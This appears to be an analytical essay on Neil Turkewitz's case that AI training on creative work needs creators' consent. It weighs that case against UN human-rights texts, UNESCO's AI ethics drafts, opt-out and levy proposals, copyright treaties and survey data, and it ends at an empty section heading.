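# Neil Turkewitz's argument that AI training on creative work needs the creator's consent

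## Neil Turkewitz and creators' rights as human rights, before 2020

Neil Turkewitz is a US copyright advocate who argues that companies are wronging writers, musicians and artists when they train generative AI on their work without asking. Training an AI system to generate text, images or sound means adjusting its internal numbers by running it over large collections of existing work, which involves copying that work. Turkewitz's complaint is partly about money but mainly about consent, meaning permission that the creator gives before the use and is free to refuse. The argument rests on dignity, personal choice and Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Turkewitz made the claim about choice to a UN expert years earlier, before generative AI, when the subject was copyright and cultural diversity.

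Copyright gives the rights holder control over copying, performing, translating or adapting a work. Farida Shaheed explains in *Copyright policy and the right to science and culture* (2014) that protection starts automatically when an author creates a work, generally lasts for at least the author's life plus 50 years, and covers the expression but not the facts or ideas in it. A licence is a legal permission to use a work on agreed terms, often for payment. Authors can sell their copyright and often do, so a licence may come from someone else and does not always carry the creator's consent. A record label, for example, can license a song that the singer would rather withhold.

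Copyright law also allows some uses of a protected work without permission. Most countries list these exceptions one by one, while the United States has a broad rule called fair use. Judges apply it case by case, considering four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. As Shaheed notes, US courts have applied the rule to parody, to thumbnail pictures in search results, and to the makers of devices that record television programmes for later viewing.

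Turkewitz spent 29 years at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the US record labels' trade body, where he was Executive Vice President, International. In *A Tribute To RIAA's Neil Turkewitz And An Extraordinary Career*, written when he left, Cary Sherman (2016), then the RIAA's chief executive, credited him with leading its work on TRIPS, the World Trade Organization agreement that backs copyright rules with trade sanctions, and on the 1996 treaties that adapted copyright to the internet. Later that year Turkewitz joined a think tank, the International Center for Law & Economics. Manne (2016), in *Truth on the Market welcomes our newest blogger, Neil Turkewitz*, listed his advisory post on US trade policy and his seat on the board of the Chamber of Commerce's intellectual property centre. The think tank's current biography, *Neil Turkewitz*, describes him as president of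 his own consulting firm and a member of the Artist Rights Alliance, a musicians' advocacy group.

Critics have used this history against him. In February 2017, during an annual week in which libraries and universities celebrate fair use, Turkewitz wrote that the organisers falsely set copyright against the public interest. Manne (2017), in *Fair use's fatal conceit*, quoted him with approval. In *Former RIAA Executive Attacks Fair Use*, the technology blog Techdirt called his complaint about misappropriation "a bit rich", since many labels had got their start by handing Black musicians' songs to white performers and claiming the copyright. The post also argued that fair use protects free expression and access to knowledge and is not simply a way of getting works cheaply. That argument does not depend on who employed Turkewitz, and both it and his own should be answered on their merits. His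 career representing record labels is a reason to check his claims closely, particularly where the interests of labels and musicians differ, but it does not show that they are false.

### Article 27 and the Covenant

Paragraph 1 of Article 27 gives everyone the right to take part freely in the community's cultural life, enjoy the arts and share in the benefits of scientific advancement. Paragraph 2 adds a right to "the protection of the moral and material interests" that come from one's own scientific, literary or artistic work. Moral interests concern an author's personal tie to a work, and material interests concern the living the author makes from it. In the AI dispute, a developer can point to scientific advancement in paragraph 1, and a novelist whose books are in the training data can point to paragraph 2.

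The Declaration is not a treaty. The matching treaty text is Article 15 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), in force since 1976. Its first paragraph recognises the rights to take part in cultural life (a), to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress (b), and to benefit from protection of an author's moral and material interests (c). Article 15 also commits states to respect the freedom needed for research and creative activity. Under Article 4, a state may limit these rights only by law, only in ways compatible with their nature, and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society.

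Neither article uses the words "copyright", "permission" or "consent", so anyone who claims they include a right to refuse has to argue for it. The Covenant binds only the states that have joined it. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, so Article 15 has moral weight there but little legal force.

### How UN bodies read the author's right

The fullest official reading of the author's human right is *General Comment No. 17* (2006), which the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adopted in November 2005. The Committee is the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, and its comments guide states without binding them. It warned against equating the author's human right with intellectual property. The human right derives from the dignity and worth of persons, and nobody can take it away. Intellectual property rights are tools that states use to encourage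 creative work and spread its results, and their owners can sell or lose them. The Committee also held that only human creators, alone or in groups, can hold the author's right, so companies can own copyrights but have no human right in them.

The right is narrower than a reader of paragraph 2 might expect. The Committee took moral interests to include being recognised as the creator of a work and objecting to distortion or other derogatory treatment of it that would harm the author's honour or reputation. Training does not obviously harm either interest, since it copies a work into a developer's systems without showing anyone an altered version, although a trained system's output might. But the list is open to additions, because the Committee wrote "include". The Committee tied material interests to an adequate standard of living. It required effective protection for them, but not necessarily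 in the form of present-day copyright. A state could make a one-time payment or give the author an exclusive right to exploit the work for a limited period.

A later paragraph, on what states owe authors when other people use their work, would help Turkewitz most. There the Committee said that states "must prevent the unauthorized use" of works that modern technology makes easy to reproduce. The Committee's examples of how to comply don't require letting an author refuse, though the quoted words alone sound like a consent rule. The examples were systems of collective administration, in which one body manages many authors' rights together, and laws that make users tell authors about a use and pay them adequately.

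In the next paragraph, the Committee told states to respect "free, prior and informed consent" for the works of indigenous peoples. It could plainly have asked for consent for all authors, but it did so only for this group. A defender of Turkewitz could answer that the author's right can therefore include a consent requirement, and that the Committee left the ordinary case to national law. That is possible, but it fits poorly with the passage that accepts a one-time payment as enough.

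The Committee nonetheless set conditions for limiting authors' rights. Any limit must be strictly necessary and proportionate, a state must choose the least restrictive measure available, and it may have to compensate authors for uses in the public interest. A government that wanted to let AI companies take works without paying would have to justify doing so. The Committee also told states not to favour authors' private interests unduly and to give due weight to the public's interest in broad access.

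Shaheed took the same position nine years later and extended it. She was the Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights, an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council. Presenting her report in March 2015, she described cultural participation and the protection of authorship as principles "designed to work in tandem" (UN Geneva, 2015). She judged copyright law against the human right and argued that it protects authors too little in some respects and restricts everyone else too much in others. She wrote that publishers and labels play an essential part in the cultural economy, but that their economic interests are not human rights and nobody should presume that they speak for authors. Even the International Publishers Association, a trade body, accepts that copyright is not in itself a human right. It calls copyright a tool that protects the human rights of "authors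 and publishers", but the Committee's reading of the right excludes publishing companies.

Shaheed wrote that "protection of authorship does not imply perfect authorial control over creative works." She recommended statutory licensing, in which the law permits a use and sets the fee, so creators have a right to be paid but cannot forbid the use. Her example was a rule that lets any musician record a published composition for a fixed fee. She thought such schemes could serve artists better than their contracts do, because a label cannot bargain down a split set by law. She wanted some uses to require no payment, including school plays with free admission and non-commercial libraries.

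She did not write with AI companies in mind, and her examples of unpaid use are small or charitable, so they give a commercial developer little support for copying millions of books for free. Her approval of statutory licensing is a bigger problem for Turkewitz, because such licensing covers commercial uses and removes the creator's power to refuse, which his argument depends on.

### What Turkewitz told Shaheed

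Turkewitz had earlier sent Shaheed comments of his own, and he quotes a passage from them in his 2020 letter to UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency. The Copyright Clearance Center republished the letter, which is the source used here, as *An Open Letter to UNESCO*. He dates the comments only to "nearly a decade ago". He could have written them for either of at least two consultations Shaheed held, one in December 2011 on the right to benefit from science, which a United Nations report describes, and one in June 2014 on copyright. The phrase fits 2011 better but doesn't settle the date. Her 2014 report may therefore not be a reply to Turkewitz, so what follows compares their positions without assuming that she was answering him.

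In the comments, Turkewitz says that all creators, wherever they live, should have a "fundamental human right to choose" how other people use their work, and that international law reflects this right. He argues that cultural hegemony, the dominance of one country's or group's culture over others, comes "not from the protection of intellectual property, but from its absence". He concedes that copyright cannot make the world's markets equal, but says that it gives individual creators "a fighting chance" to earn a living, and that a society whose creators cannot do so will produce less culture of its own. He calls the moral and economic sides of the matter inseparable.

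The passage does not explain how a lack of copyright would produce dominance. One plausible explanation is that a singer in a country where nobody enforces copyright earns nothing from her recordings, because they circulate in free copies, and gives up. A foreign star whose recordings are copied just as freely there still earns money at home and keeps recording, so over time the local audience hears more of the star and less of its own musicians.

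Something like this may well happen. Shaheed agreed that copyright is fundamental to the licensing and payment that many cultural industries depend on. European creative-industry groups made a similar argument in CEPIC's *Joint letter to the United Nation rapporteur* (2014), which they sent to her copyright consultation. They pointed to more than 230 licensed digital music services and over 37 million licensed songs in Europe.

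Those figures come from a rich market, however, and Shaheed gave a counter-example from poorer ones. Copyright applies equally to every language, but it offers little financial reason to write or publish in most of them because too few readers can pay. Readers of English, French or Spanish can choose among millions of books, while speakers of many other languages have very few. She added that stronger protection had made this worse by restricting translation. Many countries let translators work without a licence from the original author until changes to the main copyright treaty about a century ago gave copyright holders control over translation everywhere. The absence of copyright may therefore be one cause of cultural dominance, but it is hard to argue that it is the only one, or that protection never adds to the problem.

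The claim about choice has a different weakness, which is that a power granted by copyright treaties is not a human right just because the treaties grant it. Those treaties give authors exclusive rights over many uses, subject to exceptions, and if they are the international law Turkewitz has in mind, he is right that it reflects a power to choose. But the Committee and Shaheed both warned against treating rights under copyright law as human rights on that basis. A human right to choose would have to come from Article 27, whose text provides for the protection of authors' interests but does not state that the author must control each use.

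If Turkewitz is nevertheless right that the choice is a human right, the result is awkward for his former employers. Shaheed held that authors keep their human right even after they sell the copyright. A label that owned a singer's recordings could then license them for AI training under valid contracts and still need the singer's consent. The quoted comments do not address that case.

Shaheed's report does offer one basis for a better argument. She thought copyright law might under-protect authors' moral interests, because publishers and distributors have more influence over legislation than individual creators do. She suggested looking beyond attribution and integrity to interests such as artistic freedom and personal autonomy. She applied autonomy mostly to the freedom to create, including an author's freedom to adapt a work after signing away the copyright. But one could reasonably argue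 that it should also cover an author's refusal to let a work be used to train AI.

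## The 2020 letter to UNESCO: the argument step by step

Turkewitz repeated those comments to UNESCO because its experts were drafting a worldwide recommendation on the ethics of AI and had, in his view, left creators out. The Copyright Clearance Center's copy of the letter is undated, but he most likely wrote it between 15 May and 7 September 2020. He quotes a warning that a few actors could end up controlling "cultural content, data and income", which is the wording of UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May. The experts changed the phrase to "cultural content, data, markets, and income" in the 7 September revision, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Turkewitz also asks for corrections in "subsequent drafting", which suggests that he wrote before that revision. Computer Weekly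 (2020) reported that the public could comment on the May text until 31 July.

The Center has its own interest in the subject because it arranges blanket licences, each covering many works. In *C+T Keynote Address*, its chief executive, Armstrong (2025), presented its experience with these licences as a guide to licensing works for AI.

### What UNESCO left out

Turkewitz liked much of the draft. He quoted with approval its passage on dignity, which the experts defined as the intrinsic worth of each human being, and its requirement that a person or legal entity always be answerable for an AI system. He objected to the preamble, where the experts cited Article 27 for the right to share in scientific advancement but left out the author's right in the article's second paragraph. He called this a "very material omission" and asked UNESCO to correct it. He did not expect UNESCO to write copyright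 rules, which he regarded as the job of the World Intellectual Property Organization.

He was right about the preamble. His broader complaint, that the draft had no meaningful discussion of how AI affects culture, is slightly overstated. The experts also recommended AI education for artists and wanted states to help local cultural industries evaluate AI tools, so that a few companies would not dominate the market. But in these passages they discussed artists as people who might use AI. They never mentioned copyright, or the novels and pictures that developers copy to train a system.

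The September revision still contained the one-sided reference to Article 27. By then the consultation had produced more than 50,000 comments, and the experts had added a paragraph on intellectual property, in which they asked states to encourage research into who owns works made with AI.

UNESCO's member states adopted the final text on 23 November 2021. The preamble to the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) no longer refers to Article 27. It lists the Universal Declaration as a whole, along with the Covenant, which protects authors' interests in Article 15 and which the May draft had not listed. Under the chapter on culture, states should now assess how AI affects the rights or interests of intellectual property owners whose works developers use for training.

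These changes only partly repaired the text. UNESCO removed the imbalance in the preamble without stating the author's right there, and it recognised training as an issue. But in the new paragraph it only asks states to study the effects, and doesn't tell developers to get anyone's permission or pay them. The paragraph refers to owners, so it covers a label that holds a singer's copyrights more clearly than it covers the singer. States apply the whole text "on a voluntary basis". Global Partners Digital (2021), an organisation that had responded to the consultation, still expected it to carry some weight because it was the first global agreement specifically on AI that governments had negotiated. UNESCO received too many comments for anyone to trace the changes to Turkewitz.

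### The argument as premises

Turkewitz did not set out his case in steps. Reconstructed as premises, it runs like this:

1. Developers build AI systems by copying existing works, and the systems could not exist without them.
2. People made those works, and a person's dignity includes choosing how others use what that person has made.
3. A developer who takes a work for training without permission overrides that choice.
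4. The developer also makes creators help to train systems that may replace them.

It follows that training without permission wrongs the creator.

Some of this is close to Turkewitz's own words. He writes that AI "owes its very existence" to the works it ingests, and that unauthorised training would force creators to "educate" a system that could take away their livelihoods. He also calls unauthorised use part of "the erosion of human agency". The link between dignity and choice is a reconstruction, since Turkewitz never explains how a right to choose follows from dignity. He praises UNESCO's passage on dignity near the start, repeats his older comment about the right to choose in the middle, and ends by warning that rules without "personhood and choice" will produce a dehumanised society. He asks UNESCO to restore the missing half of Article 27, to pay attention to competition between AI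 and cultural workers, and to warn governments against treating training as a purely technical matter, but he does not propose a rule requiring developers to obtain consent.

The claim about dependence is true of creative work as a whole but much weaker for any one creator. A developer who deleted a single illustrator's pictures from a collection of many millions would probably notice no difference. This would matter a great deal if the complaint were that developers owe creators a share of the value, since each share might be tiny. It matters less to a complaint about choice, because someone who borrows a neighbour's bicycle without asking overrides the neighbour's choice even if the ride is short.

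Turkewitz calls AI "the very essence of a derivative work", a stronger claim than his argument needs. In copyright law, a derivative work is a new work based on an earlier one, such as a translation or a film of a novel. Authors control derivative works, so if he were right, developers would already need permission unless an exception applied. But a system that draws new pictures is not much like a translation of any one picture. In *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2024), Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, cites researchers who made 175 million targeted attempts to extract training pictures from image generators and got 94 near-identical copies. He expects such copying to become even rarer. Turkewitz anticipates this reply and rejects any theory that would allow "massive commercial use" just because the outputs are not substantially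 similar to existing works. He can reject such theories without calling AI a derivative work, because developers copy works during training whatever the system later produces.

In the letter, Turkewitz argues that allowing unauthorised training would be "a form of indentured servitude" for people "contributing to a future beyond their control". Indentured servants typically signed away several years of labour, often in return for a sea passage, and could not leave before the term ended. The comparison fits in that someone else controls the creator's work and takes the benefit, but otherwise it fits badly. A developer who copies a finished painting does not make the painter work another hour, and the painter is free to stop. Indenture also usually began with an agreement, however harsh, while Turkewitz's complaint is that nobody asked creators to agree. What he describes is closer to taking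 finished work without permission, which is a serious enough charge without the comparison to servitude.

### Choice and income

Turkewitz treats the moral and economic sides of copyright as inseparable, but they support different conclusions. The objection from autonomy is that a developer used someone's work without asking or against their will, and it applies even if that person loses no money. The objection from economic harm is that AI systems will take creators' customers, which could happen even if the developer did nothing wrong in training them. Consent answers the first objection but doesn't protect creators' income. An illustrator who refused to let a company train on her work could still lose every client to an image generator trained only on pictures whose makers had all agreed.

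In another hypothetical case, an illustrator loses nothing. She paints birds for children's books, owns her copyrights, and has work booked for the next two years. A company copies 400 pictures from her website and uses them, with millions of others, to train an image generator. The generator never produces anything that resembles her work, and her clients stay with her. When she learns what the company did, she is angry, because she thinks picture books should come from people and wants no part in a machine that makes them.

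The company has copied her work, and its system depends on a vast body of pictures that includes hers, though it would have worked just as well without her pictures. She has views about what her pictures should be for, and the company never asked about them. If dignity gives her a say over this use, the company has overridden that say. The charge that she is training her own replacement does not apply, because nobody is replacing her. She may mind that she has helped to replace other illustrators, which would be a reason for wanting to refuse but is not a loss to her. Her whole case therefore depends on the second premise, that a person's dignity includes choosing how others use their work, which is the premise Turkewitz supports with the least argument.

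### The concession about fair use

Turkewitz concedes that fair use, or exceptions in other countries' laws, may in "certain instances" allow training on "certain preexisting materials" without permission or payment. He asks only that people make that judgment "with open eyes".

It may be just a prediction about the law. In that case it does not affect his moral claim, because a legal use can still wrong someone. Even if a court allowed the company to use the illustrator's pictures, the company might have been wrong to take them. By the same reasoning, he could not treat a ruling that the company had infringed her copyright as proof that it had violated her dignity.

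Turkewitz may also mean that some training without permission is acceptable. A plausible example comes from Brauneis, who has some sympathy for developers who use works without permission to find out whether a technique works, since investors are unlikely to pay for millions of licences before anyone has shown that it does. If Turkewitz accepts cases like this, the right to choose has limits, and he needs a test for them. His objection to "massive commercial use" suggests that scale and profit would count, but he doesn't say how much, or why they should matter to a creator who objects to not being asked.

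### People learn without asking too

The blogger giovanh argues that copyright gives authors only a few listed rights, which have never included control over learning. On this view, anyone who may lawfully look at a work may learn from it, as painters do when they study other people's pictures without asking permission. If people needed a licence for every influence, only large companies could afford to make art. The blogger would let developers train on works they can lawfully view, but not on pirated copies, and accepts that artists have a real grievance when companies use their published work to compete with them.

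Turkewitz replies that machines do not read. A person can take the ideas from a book and leave the author's expression behind, he argues, but machines "learn" through reproduction, and those copies, even temporary ones, are the raw material for whatever the system produces. He puts "learn" in quotation marks because, as he complains earlier in the letter, people who describe AI in human terms lose sight of who is accountable. On this view, it is a mistake to compare a student with an AI system, because the student is a person using her own freedom, while the system is a product of a company that makes the choices about other people's pictures.

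That last point is a good one, but the contrast between ideas and expression is weaker. Brauneis finds that lawyers arguing about training use "expression" in three senses. In one, both machines and human authors use the expression in the works they learn from. In another, neither usually does. Only the third sense, which concerns the felt experience of a work, such as the pleasure of reading it, separates them. People have that experience and machines do not, which is the opposite of the difference Turkewitz describes. Brauneis thinks the law should not count this difference in the developers' favour, because copyright protects what a work can teach as well as the enjoyment it gives.

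Even so, Brauneis reaches a conclusion that helps Turkewitz. He doubts that training is equivalent to reading, partly because training exceeds the human limits that copyright law assumes. An art student might spend years absorbing the illustrator's style and would then be only one more painter. A company can process the illustrator's pictures along with millions of others and offer the result to everyone at once. The law could leave human learning unrestricted because people learn slowly and few of them become rivals. This difference in speed and scale is a better reason to treat training differently than copying alone, since a web browser also temporarily copies every picture it displays and nobody thinks that wrongs the artist.

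Brauneis also points out that human learners have no general exemption from copyright. They usually pay for the works they learn from, either directly, by buying a book, or indirectly, by using a service that advertising supports. This weakens the argument that developers should get works for free because people learn from works too, but it supports payment more than consent. A novelist who sells a book to the public cannot stop a buyer from learning to write by reading it, so if training were treated like human learning, the developer might owe her only the price of a copy.

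### Whether protecting an interest means a power to refuse

Turkewitz quotes the second paragraph of Article 27 in full, but there is a gap in his case. The paragraph protects an author's interests, which can be done without giving the author a veto. The law protects workers' interest in a safe factory, for example, through inspections and fines, without letting each worker forbid the owner to buy a machine. An author's interest in making a living could likewise be met by payment, which the UN Committee accepts in some forms.

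Turkewitz could answer that payment cannot protect every interest. If the illustrator wants no part in a machine that makes picture books, only the power to refuse would protect that interest. That is true, but the answer assumes that Article 27 protects this interest, which is the point in dispute.

The UNESCO draft itself offered a better argument, which Turkewitz did not use. The experts described privacy as essential to human dignity and agency, and they wanted people to control the use of their data through "informed consent". So they already accepted, for personal data, that respecting someone's dignity can mean asking first. Turkewitz could have asked why a photograph of the illustrator's face should get that protection when 400 pictures she painted do not. She did choose to publish the paintings, whereas people mostly don't choose to give up their private information, but publishing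 a picture for people to look at is not agreeing to every use of it, and copyright already reflects that. The comparison gives Turkewitz a respectable ethical case for consent, though he would still have little support in the text of Article 27.

Another human right may also count against requiring consent. Boucher, who makes books with AI, appeals to Article 19 of the Universal Declaration, the right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas through any media", and argues that it should cover AI as a tool for finding and sharing knowledge. This is a reason to want AI systems trained on a great deal of human work, but it gives less support to letting a company copy that work and then charge for the result. Boucher agrees, arguing that the public should receive dividends from AI instead of paying for access.

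### Reading, criticism and parody

Nobody needs an author's permission to read a published book, attack it in a review or write a parody of it. The illustrator might hate a cruel review of her bird book as much as she hates the training, but the reviewer would not have wronged her. Her objection alone is therefore not enough, and Turkewitz has to say what makes training different. He does not discuss this comparison in the letter, but he calls works the "raw materials" of AI, which suggests one possible answer. A developer processes works in bulk to build something else, while readers, critics and parodists respond to the works themselves.

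But other people also use creative work as raw material. A linguist might copy a million novels to count how often a word appears, and few people think she needs the novelists' consent. She doesn't produce novels, which seems an important difference. But if it matters only because new novels would compete with the old ones, the objection is economic, and the illustrator, who has lost no sales, can no longer make it. She would have to say that being made to contribute to pictures she disapproves of is bad in itself. Many artists would agree, but that is a claim about what she values, and the company can reply that the reviewer also used her work for a purpose she disapproves of.

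A more promising answer considers what would be lost if creators could refuse. If authors could forbid criticism, the public would get only the criticism that authors liked, and hardly anyone would license a parody of their own book. Reading needs no separate permission because publishing a book invites people to read it. Training is different because a developer can still build a system from the works of people who agree. The system may be worse, and finding and asking millions of creators would be expensive. These drawbacks are real and might justify using the work of a photographer nobody can trace. They are a poor excuse for not asking the illustrator, whose email address was on the website from which the company copied her pictures.

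## 2022 to 2024: whether opt-outs and levies can stand in for consent

When Turkewitz wrote to UNESCO, few people had used a system that could write or draw on request. In 2022 companies released the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and the chatbot ChatGPT, and creators soon learned that developers had trained such systems on their work. In an open letter quoted in Open Future's *AI, the Commons, and the limits of copyright*, critics called this training "the greatest art heist in history". Pasquale and Sun (2024) report in *Consent and Compensation* that more than 15,000 writers signed another letter, which asked AI companies to get writers' consent, credit them and pay them.

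Pasquale and Sun, law professors at Cornell and the University of Hong Kong, proposed a compromise for legislators in which some copyright owners could withdraw their works and the rest would receive payment. Turkewitz reviewed the proposal in May 2024 and rejected both the opt-out and the payments.

### An opt-out joined to a levy

Under the first half of Pasquale and Sun's proposal, a copyright owner who found that an AI system had produced a copy or close imitation of a work could send the developer a notice, with proof of copying and ownership. A developer that accepted the complaint would have to prevent a repeat. It could remove the work from its dataset, filter the system's output, or attempt "machine unlearning", which means removing a work's influence from a system after training. A developer that disagreed would have to explain why, and the two sides could still go to court. Because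 retraining is expensive, Pasquale and Sun suggested dealing with objections once a year.

Everyone else would share the money from a levy that the law would impose on AI companies for using works without a licence. If a company with $10 billion in annual revenue had to contribute 5%, for example, owners would share $500 million a year. Pasquale and Sun also calculated that a single payment of $5 million, divided equally among the nearly 200,000 books in one well-known training collection, would come to about $25 a book. But they pointed out that many companies could pay, and could do so every year. Small or non-profit developers might owe little or nothing, and a company that licensed its training data would get a discount. A 1992 US law set a precedent by putting a 2% charge on digital audio recorders and passing the money to musicians and publishers.

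They argued that sending a notice is cheap, while taking a copyright case through the US federal courts costs $278,000 on average, which few illustrators can afford. The levy, they said, would stop companies from keeping benefits gained unfairly from other people's labour. It would also protect AI development, which needs people to keep writing and drawing because systems that learn from the output of earlier systems can get worse over time.

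But Pasquale and Sun would let an owner opt out of training only after she had documented an infringing output. The illustrator of bird books, whose work the generator never imitated, would get a share of the levy but could not stop the company from training on her work. This also weakens their defence of the levy. They say that an owner who finds the payment too low can opt out and bargain for more, or withhold the work, but only an owner who had documented an infringing output could do that.

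### Training as a use that exhausts the work

Pasquale and Sun circulated a draft dated 1 May, and Turkewitz published his review on 29 May. In *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing* (2025), Kaufman, an executive at the Copyright Clearance Center, quotes a long passage from the review and cites Turkewitz to support the view that the law should override consent only where a market has failed.

Turkewitz calls training "a thoroughly consumptive use rather than a secondary one". He says a licence for it might be "a single transaction that exhausts the entire value of the underlying work". He therefore rejects four alternatives to consent for training. An opt-out lets developers use a work unless the owner objects. Non-voluntary licensing is the statutory licensing that Shaheed recommended, with payment but no veto. An extended collective licence begins as an agreement with a body that represents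 many owners, and the law then extends it to owners who never joined. A levy raises money for creators but gives them no power to refuse. Turkewitz accepts that such tools may suit secondary uses. Photocopying a chapter for a class might be one, since the author's main income comes from selling the book.

When Turkewitz calls copying "consumptive", he probably means that training can use up the demand for a work. The word is odd because people can still buy and read a novel after a company has trained on it. But if a company trains a generator on a composer's catalogue of background music and her advertising clients switch to the generator, the training licence may be her last sale. She needs to be able to turn down a low offer, which a levy would prevent.

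This is a good argument in the composer's case, but the bird illustrator kept all her clients, so training did not exhaust the value of her work. A training licence also doesn't have to be a single transaction. The Center's own AI licences are non-exclusive, so an owner can sell the same permission again to another company. Turkewitz writes only that training "might" exhaust a work's value, which is too weak a premise for ruling out all four devices for AI training in general.

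This argument is also mostly about income. In the UNESCO letter, the right to refuse followed from dignity and personal choice, but here the main reason is that sellers need to be able to refuse in order to get a fair price.

### The treaty argument

Turkewitz adds that international law forbids these devices. The main copyright treaty, the Berne Convention of 1886, bans formalities, which are steps such as registration that an author must take to have or use copyright. He argues that an opt-out is a formality because authors would have to act to keep control over training.

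Defenders of opt-outs can answer that an author who does nothing still owns the copyright, and that an objection only narrows an exception to it. Even so, a photographer who has never heard of the scheme loses control over training. European lawmakers evidently did not think the ban prevented them from adopting an opt-out. *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025) describes the exception the European Union adopted in 2019, which lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has expressly objected. The ban also protects only foreign authors, so a country can still impose requirements on its own. The United States already requires Americans to register a work before suing over it, but exempts most foreigners.

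Whether the ban applies to Pasquale and Sun's opt-out depends on whether Congress would also give developers a free licence to train until an owner validly objected. Pasquale and Sun mention this possibility but take no position on it. If Congress did grant such a licence, Turkewitz's complaint would be strong. Otherwise, owners would keep whatever right to sue they have now, and the notice would be an extra remedy.

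His second legal argument uses the three-step test in Article 9 of the Convention. First, a country may allow copying without permission only in "certain special cases". Second, the copying must not get in the way of the work's "normal exploitation", meaning the usual ways of earning money from it. Third, any harm, or prejudice, to the legitimate interests of the author must stay within reason. Turkewitz concedes that a levy might reduce the prejudice, which helps with the third step. But he says that training conflicts with normal exploitation, so an exception for it fails the second step however generous the levy is.

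The logic is sound if training does conflict with normal exploitation. Turkewitz's best evidence is that owners already sell licences for training. Kaufman cites a count of more than two dozen publicly confirmed deals between AI developers and media owners since mid-2023, and Pasquale and Sun list OpenAI's agreements with the *Financial Times*, the Associated Press and others. A sceptic can call this evidence circular, because companies buy licences partly out of fear that the law requires them, and much of the market would disappear if the law plainly allowed training. Kaufman's partial reply is that developers also want material that is not online, which they would have to pay to access anyway. That demand helps a newspaper with a private archive more than an illustrator whose work is on a public website.

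Turkewitz joins his moral and legal claims in his last sentence, where he says that "sound public policy and international law" both require effective consent. The moral claim doesn't depend on the treaty or on a favourable ruling on fair use, but the treaty helps his case by giving governments a reason to act even if they don't share his view of dignity.

Relying on the second step has a drawback, however, because it protects works that people exploit commercially. A poet who posts her work online for free and would never sell it has little normal exploitation for training to conflict with, but on the moral claim she has as much right to be asked as a best-selling novelist.

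### What the survey and opt-out figures show

Opponents of opt-outs often point out that about 95% of artists think developers need their consent, yet fewer than 10% of those who could opt out of one training scheme did so. On these figures, opt-outs seem to fail nearly everyone.

In *New survey shows 89% of UK artists want the Government to better*, DACS, a British society that manages artists' copyrights, reported that 95% of artists felt developers should ask before training on their work. It ran the survey at the end of 2023 and received 1,000 responses. According to The Independent's *Visual artists need better protection from AI, group warns*, DACS sent the survey to its 180,000 artist members around the world, and some of the replies came from people who represent artists. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer, so the true share among all artists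 could well be lower.

The second number comes from Stable Audio, a music generator that Stability AI launched in September 2023 and trained on about 800,000 tracks from AudioSparx, a stock music library. Stability AI's *Training data* states that all AudioSparx artists could opt out. DailyAI's *Stable Audio produces hi-fidelity AI-generated music* (2023) put the share who reportedly opted out at "around 10%", slightly more than the "fewer than 10%" that campaigners quote. DailyAI's figure is not an audited count. Musicians who stayed in would share the profits.

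The DACS respondents were mostly visual artists answering a question about principle, while the AudioSparx musicians were stock musicians deciding on a particular paid offer. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 AudioSparx musicians held the same views as the DACS respondents. Of these, 950 would think Stability AI should ask first, and 100 would opt out. At least 850 would therefore think the company should ask first but still not opt out.

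Some of the 850 might never have seen the notice, and others might have meant to object and not got round to it. But many could have read the offer and liked it, because people who want to be asked don't necessarily want to say no. Most patients expect a surgeon to ask before operating, and most of them agree to the operation. In the DACS survey, 84% said they would join a scheme that paid them when AI systems used their work. The figures therefore cannot show that opt-outs override 85% of artists. They do illustrate that an opt-out treats the musician who missed the email the same as the one who was happy with the money, because it can't tell them apart without asking.

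Pasquale and Sun expect few owners to opt out, and offer this as reassurance that developers would still have enough data. They compare it to banking, where customers generally dislike having their information shared but almost never opt out. They also think many owners would lack the resources to withdraw their works. These points support Turkewitz's argument more than theirs, since they suggest that not opting out is poor evidence of consent.

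Even creators who object may be unable to keep their work out of AI training. Pasquale and Sun describe a German stock photographer who asked for his pictures to be removed from a training dataset and received a refusal and an invoice for $979. Rendle and colleagues note that owners do not control every site where copies of their work appear, and that compliance with a website's standard instructions to data-collecting programs is voluntary. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musician Anders Manga Jerry Anders files pro se copyright complaint* (2025), a musician who says he opted out in 2025 is suing Stability AI in a dispute over Stable Audio and alleges that the company went on using his recordings.

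An opt-out scheme that notified every creator personally, offered a one-click refusal and waited a few months before training would respect far more people's choices. But a developer that can notify every creator of an opt-out can ask for permission in the same message.

### The cost of asking

AI developers often cannot contact every owner, which is the main practical objection to a consent rule. Microsoft told the US Copyright Office that even when a work's owner is known, "it is not feasible to achieve the scale of data necessary" by obtaining consent. Kaufman, who quotes the remark, answers with voluntary collective licensing, which means blanket licences for the works of owners who have chosen to join. This is not among the devices Turkewitz rejects, and it is compatible with his argument as long as joining is a real choice. Kaufman's employer would profit from such licensing, though,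 and the AI licence it introduced in July 2024 covers companies' internal use of published material, which is far smaller in scale than training a public chatbot on much of the internet.

Developers may need less training data than they say. Pasquale and Sun cite researchers who matched the quality of an existing image generator with roughly 70 million images, about 3% of the usual data. The researchers found about that many images under licences that already allow reuse. Money is not obviously the obstacle either. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) gives an estimate that the major AI companies had spent about $1 billion on content licences, or 0.1% of what they expected to spend on AI, although asking every creator for consent would cost much more.

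A consent rule could also help the largest companies by pricing out their rivals. Investors valued the music generator Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026, and Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) describes its deals with two big music companies. A few students with a good idea could not sign such deals. A levy has an advantage here, because legislators can set it near zero for small developers. Turkewitz could reply that start-ups have to pay for computers too, and that consent lets creators choose whom to help. The illustrator might let a university use her pictures for free and refuse a large company at any price. This would reduce the problem, but a start-up would still have to find her and thousands like her.

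### Who gets to say yes

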